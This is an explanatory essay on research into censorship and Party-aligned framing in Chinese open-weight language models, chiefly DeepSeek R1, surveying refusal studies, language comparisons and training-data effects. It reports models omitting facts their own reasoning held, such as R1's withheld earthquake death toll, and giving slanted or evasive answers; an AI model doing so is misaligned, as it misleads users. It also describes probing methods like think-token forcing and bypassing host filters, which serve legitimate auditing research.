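# David Bandurski on DeepSeek, censorship and Party narratives in open-weight models

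## What do Bandurski and the China Media Project argue about DeepSeek?

David Bandurski is the executive director of the China Media Project, an independent research group that studies the Chinese media and the language the Chinese Communist Party uses to direct them. He and his colleagues argue that chatbots built in China refuse forbidden questions and also lean toward the Party's positions in the answers they do give. Several of these models are free to download, so products that developers in other countries build with them can have the same slant. The argument began with DeepSeek, a company from Hangzhou.

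Bandurski joined the group in 2004, after a master's degree in journalism. An older biography at Places Journal, *David Bandurski*, mentions a 2007 Human Rights Press Award for an investigation of China's internet censorship guidelines. He also co-founded Decoding China, which ChinaFile's *David Bandurski* describes as a guide to the official Chinese meaning of terms in international relations. His group's work on AI also treats official words as terms of art, and much of it depends on what a Chinese regulator means by "accurate" or "safe".

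Before DeepSeek released its R1 model in late January 2025, some observers had expected censorship to hold Chinese AI back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) cites a prediction by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censorship made Chinese language models unlikely to approach the level of ChatGPT. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported that R1 matched recent OpenAI models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 models, but the argument developed around R1.

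R1 is an open-weight model. A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its reply to any input. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone may download, run and alter the model, but the company keeps the training data private. Many people loosely call this open source. DeepSeek can put filters on the version it hosts for its own app, but those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. Developers may also build products on R1 without crediting DeepSeek.

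### Who wrote what

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project who lived in Beijing from 2019 to 2022 and has training in data journalism, made the project's case against DeepSeek in 2025. He set it out in *DeepSeeking Truth* on 10 February, about three weeks after R1 appeared. Two more articles followed in June. "China's Global AI Firewall", published on 12 June, seems to be the research that Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites, under Colville's name, as a sign of tightening control over R1. *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*, published on 24 June, extended the argument to countries outside China.

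Bandurski appears to have published no article on DeepSeek that year under his own byline, either in English or under his Chinese name, Ban Zhiyuan (班志远). The argument comes from the China Media Project, which he directs, and Colville wrote it.

Bandurski is listed last on *Guided Intelligence* (February 2026), a fifty-page report, after Colville, Yang Mengli and Jordyn Haime. The four are not credited with separate parts, so the claims belong to all of them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence campaigns, funded the work but left responsibility for the conclusions with the four writers. The agency's mission gives it an interest in the subject, which is a reason to examine the methods closely.

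Bandurski's solo writing on AI concerns its use in propaganda. His essay *AI for Human Propaganda*, written in the spring of 2026 for Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project's publication on Chinese-language media, does not discuss DeepSeek. It describes a forum in Zhengzhou where officials and state media celebrated AI as a means of producing "positive energy", the Party's phrase for uplifting content that shows it in a good light. The group has kept to its position. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* (July 2026) repeats the findings of both *DeepSeeking Truth* and *Guided Intelligence*, and adds a few questions put to a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI.

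### Guidance and censorship

Colville was responding to a common view in early 2025 that DeepSeek's censorship was minor or easy to remove. A Silicon Valley chief executive had told the *Wall Street Journal* that DeepSeek was harmless apart from some "half-baked PRC censorship". The technology writer Kevin Xu had pointed out that V3, the DeepSeek model before R1, would discuss Tiananmen when run on a local computer, and programmers were already offering "uncensored" copies of R1. Running the model locally or using an uncensored copy would be a reasonable solution if refusals were the only problem.

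Colville's reply centers on a Party term, public opinion guidance (*yulun daoxiang*), which the leadership took up after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Guidance is broader than censorship, because it includes shaping information as well as withholding it. Colville lists its methods as keeping reporters away from events, ordering the media to stress certain facts and interpretations, running narrative campaigns, and drowning out unwelcome news with preferred material. In his 2026 essay, Bandurski also traces the policy to the aftermath of Tiananmen, and he links it to the Party's belief that it must control news and public discussion to keep the regime stable.

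Colville uses the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008 as an illustration. Badly built schools collapsed on thousands of children, and Chinese reporters at first defied an order not to cover the disaster and interviewed parents digging in the rubble. Within several days the Party had regained control of the story. The earthquake stayed in the news, but it was now presented as an unavoidable natural disaster in which soldiers and officials came to the rescue. Further directives told the media not to "look back" at causes. There was plenty of later coverage, but none of it reported who had built the schools. When Colville asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died, its answer followed the same pattern.

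So a test that only counts refusals to questions about forbidden subjects will miss most of what the group is looking for. It may also mislead, since a model that has stopped refusing seems free of censorship.

### Hard and soft propaganda

Colville and colleagues use the term "hard propaganda" for a reply that states the official position bluntly and as the only truth. Such replies tend to be short, without the headings and lists that chatbots often use, and full of phrases that Chinese diplomats use. Their example comes from R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of May 2025. Asked how to organise and support the Taiwanese democracy movement online, the model replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and that any attempt to split the country was impermissible. On the use of online platforms, it said only that "we support positive and healthy online interactions", where "we" almost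 certainly means the Chinese government.

Soft propaganda looks like an ordinary answer. The facts may all be true, but the favourable ones come first and criticism is crowded under one heading, or the model declines to give a disputed figure, citing accuracy. Another tactic is to treat criticism as a matter of foreign taste. Asked whether Xi Jinping is a good president, DeepSeek said some people appreciate results such as economic growth. It attributed criticism to the critics' preferences, saying others might object to measures on civil liberties "based on their own values and beliefs about governance models acceptable to them".

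Colville had quoted the same closing words a year earlier, from an answer that Xu obtained by running V3 on his own computer. The answer therefore seems to date from the turn of 2025 and to come from a model older than R1. In full, it gave four points in Xi's favour, then put the criticisms in a fifth, along with a rebuttal.

Hard propaganda is easier to identify than soft propaganda, because anyone can match a hard answer almost word for word against foreign ministry statements. Calling an answer soft propaganda takes judgement, since a cautious chatbot may hedge about any living politician. A comparison would settle the question, and Colville made a small one. ChatGPT, asked the same sort of question about Xi, gave his critics and supporters equal space.

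### The rules behind the answers

The group traces these answers to regulation. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator under the Party's Central Committee, issued its Interim Measures for generative AI. The measures require services to respect "core socialist values", the Party's official list of virtues for state, society and citizen, which rules out inciting the overthrow of the socialist system or harming the image of the state. Training data and answers must also be accurate and reliable. Colville argues that in practice "accurate" means official. In the reasoning it displays before answering, R1 treated government statistics as the ones to trust.

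A company must then file its model with the regulator before releasing it to the public in China. According to Colville and colleagues, the filing covers how the company labelled and vetted its data, the questions it used to test the model, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that cut an answer short. They take the keyword figure from a how-to guide on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, not from the regulation. The regulator's staff reportedly also test the models.

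A technical standard, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, lists 31 risks that a model's outputs must avoid, with breaches of core socialist values at the top. Colville, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), adds that developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. He dates the standard to March 2025, but the later report gives May. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write a set of sample questions, which indicate what testers want to catch. One, listed under separatism, asks how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media. The only question about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country online, without evidence, of developing them.

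These rules affect downloaded models differently. A keyword filter on a company's server is not part of the download, but rules about training data can affect the weights, and so can any further training a company does to get its model through the tests. The argument depends on these effects on the weights, but the evidence for them is indirect, because the regulator does not publish its pass marks and companies do not disclose their keyword lists and assessments. The timing also complicates the argument, because the standard took effect on 1 November 2025, nine months after R1 came out. However, Colville notes that the standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024 and that the large companies knew of it.

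DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1. Colville and colleagues find almost no guidance in it, but they put R1-0528 among the most guided models. Since the same company produced both under the same laws, the rules evidently leave room for choices in training, and a model's Chinese origin does not by itself determine how it will answer.

### How the 2026 report tested the models

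*Guided Intelligence*, which its authors call a qualitative study, tested models from ten companies, including Chinese developers and firms elsewhere that had built on Chinese models. It presents full case studies of Alibaba's Qwen family, Kimi-K2-Thinking from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that runs on DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's own models supply many of the examples but have no case study. The researchers asked questions in English and a varying selection of other languages, including Malay, Indonesian, Thai, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic.

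In most cases the researchers ran the model on their own machines or through an outside host to avoid the maker's filters. They tested Kimi both with and without its maker's additions. Their guidelines require a new conversation for each question and fixed settings, such as the one that controls how random the wording is. They repeated a question only "if there was a reasonable doubt" about the first answer, rather than asking every question three times.

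That rule matters because, according to the same appendix, DeepSeek answers a sensitive question with hard propaganda most of the time and gives a full answer in a few cases. A tester who expects propaganda and gets it has no reason to ask again, so the occasional full answer goes unrecorded. A tester who gets a bland answer and moves on may miss the propaganda.

Testing of this kind can show that guided answers exist, which models give them, and what they look like. The researchers found them in models from enough companies that their existence is hard to dispute. The tests cannot show how often a user would get such an answer, or how one model or language compares with another. The main finding is that none of the ten companies' models were completely free of guidance, but one guided answer is enough to fail that standard. Apart from a chart of how R1-0528's replies to a single question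 varied between hosts, the report gives no rates. It also does not mention asking American models the political questions, although the researchers did test ChatGPT and Claude with a request for dangerous information.

One piece of its evidence is weaker than it looks. To expose a model's hidden reasons, the researchers used "think token forcing", in which the tester writes the opening of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. In their published example, a small Qwen3 model was asked about China's international reputation. The opening they wrote referred to the model's "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and began a numbered list of things it must do in every answer. The model continued the list: be positive, focus on achievements, avoid criticism. Colville and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had such instructions. But the opening already presupposed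 them, and a language model will usually complete a list that someone else has begun. Trying the same opening with France in place of China would have been a useful check.

### The argument in four premises

Put together from Colville's articles and the joint report, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Chinese rules shape the models.* A chatbot cannot legally reach the Chinese public without passing political tests, so developers choose data and train their models with those tests in view.

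2. *The shaping goes beyond refusals.* It affects which facts an answer includes, in what order, and whose word counts as neutral. Removing the refusals leaves all this in place.

3. *It survives adaptation by others.* Colville and colleagues report that no attempt they examined to retrain or "de-censor" a Chinese model removed the guidance entirely. They put this down to the cost of retraining and to how little most developers know about China. The whole case leans on this premise, because if ordinary fine-tuning did the job, the first two would describe a defect that any competent developer could repair.

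4. *Wide adoption therefore spreads official narratives abroad.* Users may not notice, since the licences do not oblige a company to name the model underneath its product. Here the authors are more careful than their headings, one of which speaks of a "Trojan horse". In June 2025 Colville wrote that DeepSeek "could" become a vehicle for authoritarian influence, and the 2026 report holds that Europeans "could plausibly" meet Chinese government narratives in this way. For that to happen people have to ask these products about China, which the users of a Brazilian legal research tool built on Qwen may seldom do. They also have to believe the answer, and on that point Colville and colleagues offer no prediction: some readers may accept the propaganda along with the facts around it, and others may reject both.

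## What do DeepSeek's models say about Taiwan, Tiananmen and other sensitive subjects?

DeepSeek's models handle sensitive questions in three main ways. A filter on the hosted version can delete or block an answer, the model itself can refuse, or it can give a full answer that states the official position.

The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's hosted chatbot about Taiwan in English. The chatbot wrote in a 662-word analysis that Taiwan operates in practice as an independent state with its own government and military. Seconds later, "Let's talk about something else" replaced the text. *Erasing Content! How Is China AI DeepSeek Better than US Competitors?* (Morris and Messinger, 2025) describes the same thing happening with questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Morris and Messinger write for a conservative American campaign group, but DW's experience supports their account. In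 both tests the model had already begun to answer, so a filter outside the model probably removed the text.

The other two behaviours come from the model itself. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. It replied that it could not answer because it was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". When they asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 declared Taiwan part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party, but it never described the movement. In both cases R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning. Naseh and colleagues report that such replies persist when people run R1 without DeepSeek's servers.

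### The Wenchuan earthquake

In February 2025, Colville tested for signs of guidance less obvious than any of these replies. He used DeepSeek's own app, a copy of R1 hosted by Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), and "uncensored" copies on the China Media Project's own computers. He found signs of guidance in all three settings. R1 was too big for the project's computers, so the local copies were smaller models, and any difference between them and the app could come from the model's size as well as from a filter.

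His main example was the question about schoolchildren killed in the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in Sichuan. R1's answer described a rapid rescue effort and the government's "deep sorrow", and concluded that China had made "remarkable progress in disaster prevention". It gave no death toll, but said that officials had compiled the statistics with "scientific rigor" and that official channels would have them.

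R1's visible reasoning did include the official estimate of about 5,000 and noted that international groups believed the toll was much higher. It then cited a duty under Chinese law to avoid "inaccurate or unsubstantiated" information, and included a plan to mention the relief effort and the officials' "humanistic concerns". When Colville questioned the model about its rationale, it gave a further aim of not provoking "negative comments about the government", though this may be a justification composed afterwards.

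He also asked the hosted R1 to describe stereotypes of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, putting the question twice in each language he used. R1 listed stereotypes and countered them with "realities", such as the claim that the city is now safe and prosperous. In its reasoning for a French answer, it blamed international media for "portraying Urumqi as a place of ethnic conflict and surveillance".

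One test included a control question. When asked in English how many Taiwanese people identify as Taiwanese, an uncensored copy of a DeepSeek model said 50 to 60 percent, then raised doubts about pollsters' wording. It gave only a percentage when asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish. This comparison is a good way to detect soft propaganda because it separates caution about Taiwan from general caution about polls, but the test used only one pair of questions.

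### From R1 to R1-0528

Four months later, in the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), Colville compared the original R1 with R1-0528. The original's answers listed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail, with a slight lean toward the official view. R1-0528's answers included less about the disputes, opened by calling China's claims "well grounded in history and jurisprudence", and praised China's approach as peaceful and responsible.

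Data from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that tests what chatbots will discuss, suggested a wider change. SpeechMap put 50 China-sensitive questions to several models, and another AI model classified the answers as complete, evasive or refused. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52 percent of the questions, the first R1 to 30 percent and R1-0528 to 2 percent. Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasions, not refusals. In English, R1-0528 remained relatively open.

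Colville suspects that DeepSeek tightened control of its models because the Chinese state had begun to rely on them. By the end of February 2025, 72 local governments were adapting them for public services. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether anyone asked DeepSeek for the change.

### What the larger studies count as censorship

Naseh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal. "Global censorship" covers requests that most companies' models refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. "Local censorship" covers questions that R1 avoids but models like OpenAI's or Meta's will answer. The distinction matters because many prompts about China are also requests for something dangerous. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83 percent of an existing collection of 1,156 sensitive prompts.

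Colville and colleagues report that DeepSeek refused to explain in English how to organise anonymous cross-border protests, citing the safety of the participants and the laws of various countries. They attribute the refusal to China's policy of non-interference in other countries' affairs. But a cautious American model might have refused for the same reasons DeepSeek gave, and they report no comparison with one.

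To isolate local censorship, Naseh and colleagues began with 96 subjects drawn from an archive of deleted Chinese articles kept by China Digital Times, a media group that tracks censorship. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the prompts that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 in English. R1 answered 97.3 percent of them with a positive, formulaic statement about China and refused the other 2.7 percent.

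The figure of 10,030 reflects how many subjects can set off such replies, but not how often they occur, because the researchers discarded every prompt that R1 answered properly. To measure the rate, they wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored its replies to all 30 questions on 66 subjects, and to more than 90 percent of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was about two thirds, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

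The researchers also gave the 10,030 prompts to V3. It gave formulaic answers to 12.92 percent and refused 0.48 percent, mostly questions about Tiananmen. Like SpeechMap's results, this suggests that R1 was more restricted than V3, although the prompts exaggerate the gap because the researchers had chosen them from those R1 failed on. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3 percent. People who use a small "DeepSeek R1" in English may therefore see very little censorship.

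Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, arrived at much lower figures for R1 itself. They took 646 topics from the same archive and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. They did this in February and March 2025 through DeepSeek's API, the connection that lets other software use the model. They counted two things as censorship:

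- *Hard refusal.* The user gets neither reasoning nor an answer. This happened with 12 topics, or 1.9 percent. Four of these produced the error message "Content Exists Risk", which points to a filter, and eight came back blank.
- *Semantic divergence.* The reasoning deals with the topic, but the answer contains none of the topic's keywords. This happened with 72 topics, or 11.1 percent.

Neither occurred with 20 control topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

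Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they define censorship. A recital about Taiwan that uses the word "Taiwan" passes the keyword test, but Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. The Wenchuan answer might not count as censored under either definition, because it discussed the earthquake and included reasoning. Both of Naseh and colleagues' types of censorship require the reasoning to be missing.

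R1 also behaved differently for Qiu and colleagues in a way that definitions can't explain, since every non-empty reply they received came with on-topic reasoning. The cause could be the language, the wording of the prompts or how they accessed the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to suspect access. On 100 China-sensitive questions, R1 diverged from a set of mostly Western models, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

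Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have said without interference. They gave its reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the expected answer, and compared it with R1's real answer. R1's real answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government", and on broad themes they more often used words such as "innovation". Qiu and colleagues see this as suppression combined with traces of propaganda. I doubt the word counts are enough to show that, because V3 was responding to R1's reasoning and would probably use words like "objective" and "dimension" to evaluate it. "Innovation" is common in the *People's Daily*, as they point out, but also in a lot of other Chinese writing.

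*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. The reviewers judged that 78 percent of DeepSeek's answers had propaganda framing and 34 percent contained factual errors. The sample is small, but the result agrees with SpeechMap's finding that DeepSeek usually gives a slanted answer when asked about these subjects in Chinese.

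### Questions about other countries

Most of these tests concern subjects that are taboo in China, but the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, from its 2026 report, tested DeepSeek on Estonia and its security. DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 in fairly neutral terms, but became more evasive as the questions turned to more recent events. It often declined to answer questions about a 2023 claim by Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it described mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism, while Western chatbots gave recent examples.

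The service also asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, and estimated that about 80 percent of the answer consisted of Chinese talking points. A reply about the killings in Bucha also inserted China's support for "peace and dialogue", and DeepSeek refused to answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. The service doesn't give the model version, test date or number of questions, so readers can't tell how typical these answers are.

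A larger test followed in April 2026. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tested four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2, with the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. Another AI model, Claude, scored how far the answers shifted focus from the country in the question to China. DeepSeek switched to the Party's messages in about one in four answers on politically sensitive topics. Answers about cuisine and geography showed little of this, except when the question was about Taiwan.

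This supports the Estonian finding that the effect reaches beyond China, but suggests a different explanation. The topic triggered the official language, regardless of which country the researcher named or that country's relations with Beijing. The Estonian answers seem to be a by-product of training a model to be careful about human rights and sovereignty in general. The researcher asked each question once per language through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. The one-in-four figure therefore describes what an OpenRouter user might see, and a downloaded copy could behave differently.

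### Can a model explain its own answers?

The Estonian service reports that DeepSeek "states that it is programmed to follow strict guidelines". The service also treats the word "we" in an answer about the Donbas as proof that the system copies text from government statements. Neither inference is reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible description of its rules without having access to them, and it can learn to write "we" from thousands of official statements without copying any of them.

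R1's reasoning is better evidence, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can draw on it. In the Wenchuan example, the reasoning included an estimate of the deaths that the answer left out. That omission is clear whatever caused it, but the explanation in R1's reasoning is less certain. It may be incomplete, or it may imitate how a cautious Chinese official would explain himself.

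R1's reasoning can also follow the official line from the start. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a ten-question benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English. Its reasoning included a plan to "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Comparing the reasoning with the answer, as Qiu and colleagues did, would reveal little suppression there because both follow that line.

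The list of instructions from Alibaba's Qwen3 is harder to judge because Colville supplied its opening words. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) says that the researchers "goaded" the model into producing it. Supplying the opening called for a comparison with other countries, which Colville ran and reported in the China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026). When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 wrote that it should be "neutral and objective". Only the lists for China included an instruction to stay positive. When the question was about China's human rights reputation, the list also said to avoid "direct references to Western countries or their standards". The lists for China stayed the same when he repeated the prompts.

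So the leading sentence alone doesn't explain the result. Qwen3 treats China differently, at least under this prompt. But the list doesn't prove that Alibaba wrote such instructions, since a model trained on a lot of favourable material about China could complete the sentence the same way. Colville says the method is still being tested. The finding is also about Qwen3, so it isn't direct evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1.

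Researchers can look inside a model instead of relying on how it describes itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government, one in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3. To test their effect, the researchers turned each feature up and down while the model answered 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and press freedom. This can show whether a pattern inside the model affects its answers, but not whether the company intended the effect.

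### DeepSeek V4

There is less evidence on DeepSeek's 2026 models. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American reference models. Its AI centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and published results on capability and cost, but none on political narratives.

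The best available numbers come from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would write social media posts promoting a given claim. It compared 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including the army's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests, with a control set of 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. All the prompts were in English. The table shows how often a model produced a post that kept the claim intact.

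| Model | Uncontroversial claims | China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also complied less often, so some of DeepSeek's drop may reflect ordinary caution about political posts. But GPT-5.6 Sol fell by only 18 points, compared with 55 for V4 Pro and 78 for V4 Flash. Writing a post to order is also a different task from answering a question. Quelle and colleagues could not separate what the models had learned from filters that a host might have added. For Kimi K3 they could identify part of the cause, because Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts.

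## Do the answers change with the language of the question?

Colville and colleagues say that some Qwen models give guided answers in English that they don't give in other languages. Many people who tested Chinese chatbots assumed that propaganda would appear only in Chinese, which Colville and colleagues call a misconception. The finding matters outside China, where few people write to chatbots in Chinese.

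Their evidence comes from two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that many developers build on, at first seemed almost free of control. It discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but kept to the Party line on religious freedom and on human rights in Tibet. Asked about China's international reputation, it listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi.

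They also tested a larger model from the Qwen3 series, which Alibaba released in May 2025. It refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, often using phrases from government statements. When they asked in English about Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, the model strongly defended the government. In Thai and Hindi, it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

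The order of languages isn't consistent across these results. Thai and Hindi speakers got the less critical answer from Qwen2.5 and the more critical one from Qwen3, though on a different question. Colville and colleagues suggest that companies may fine-tune a model separately for the laws and audience of each language. In their case studies they mention a policy of three prompts per question, but they don't say how many answers they used for either comparison. Even three answers per language would be a small sample, because a model's answers can change from one attempt to the next.

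### Tests that found little difference

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, found that the language of the question made almost no difference. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, RSF staff put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to the hosted versions of DeepSeek V3, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. They describe the results in English, French and Japanese as "almost identical" to those in Mandarin, with the chatbots either refusing to answer or keeping to the official position.

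RSF gives no figures for each language, so readers can't check how similar the "almost identical" answers were. Its testers also set every account to simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, whatever language they typed in. A company could apply different rules to an account with English settings. Filters removed some answers, including one that vanished as DeepSeek began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

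NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published figures for both languages. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested DeepSeek, Ernie, Qwen, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread.

| Result | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 40% | 42% |
| Gave no answer | 20% | 24.67% |
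| Debunked the claim | 40% | 33.33% |
| Advanced Beijing's position | 51.33% | 52.67% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because a chatbot can promote Beijing's position without repeating the claim. Lin and Sadeghi conclude that the bias is part of the models' design and doesn't depend on language. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers in each language, so the largest difference, in debunking, comes to ten answers. That difference is too small to show that Mandarin makes the chatbots less accurate, but it doesn't rule out an effect of language. Seven of the ten claims were about Taiwan, a subject on which Chinese models keep to the official line in almost any language.

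### Tests that found a large difference

The language gap is much wider on subjects further from the Party's core concerns. CEIAS ran its test in English on 37 countries and territories, then repeated all the questions in Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of answers that replaced the country in question with material about China rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. It rose from 35 to 75 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 8 to 62 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5, but stayed at about 14 percent for Qwen 3.5.

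The question about each country's Taiwan policy already produced such answers 71 percent of the time in English, and 95 percent in Mandarin. The question about how a country treats political opposition produced them 23 percent of the time in English and 65 percent in Mandarin. This helps explain why RSF and NewsGuard saw so little difference between languages, since they mostly asked about subjects on which the models had little room to get worse. The gaps are too wide to be due to chance, but the two runs were almost four weeks apart, and OpenRouter may have sent them to different hosts.

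CAISI found a similar gap in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26 percent of a set of Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese.

### Refusals in Chinese and American models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared Chinese models with American ones by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, and classified short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals.

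| Model | Country of origin | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 3% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0% |

Pan and Xu report that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. So Chinese models still refused more than American ones, on the whole, when the question was in English. Pan and Xu plot the refusal rates for English questions in a chart but don't give the percentages, and they tested Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

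Some of the difference between languages may come from how the prompts are worded. In Pan and Xu's published list of prompts, one refers to the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English but uses the more neutral "June Fourth incident" in Chinese. Another refers to Taiwan in English and to the "Republic of China" in Chinese.

Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive subjects, such as China's domestic violence law. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so technical weakness or general caution can't explain all of the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that regulation drives refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the result.

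The refusal rates leave out slanted answers, but Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key fact. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese missed them all, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

### What a model has read

A model might favour Beijing because of the text it learned from or because of how its maker then trained it to answer. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. The company then trains it further on chosen examples to shape its answers. The Party can affect pretraining without any contact with the company, because it controls so much of what people publish in Chinese.

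In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence through six studies. They first searched the Chinese section of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They looked for long passages that matched either news articles scripted by the Party's propaganda department or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the section, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

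Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

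To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13b, an American open-weight model trained on little Chinese text. They made three versions, one with scripted news, one with other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and one with ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave each version the same kind of further training in English and asked it about China.

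After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of text had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 examples, the version trained on scripted news answered in Chinese that China was a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web text still answered that it was an autocracy. The effect spread most strongly to traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. English answers also changed, but less.

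This is the best evidence that training text alone can produce a slant, because the researchers controlled what text the model was trained on. It can't show how large the effect is in commercial models, whose makers don't disclose their training data. To study commercial models, Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw each pair in one language without labels, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time.

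Another AI model then judged answers from a wider set of models. It chose the Chinese version 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Beijing doesn't regulate either model, so a Chinese answer that is more favorable to the Party isn't enough to show that a Chinese developer arranged it.

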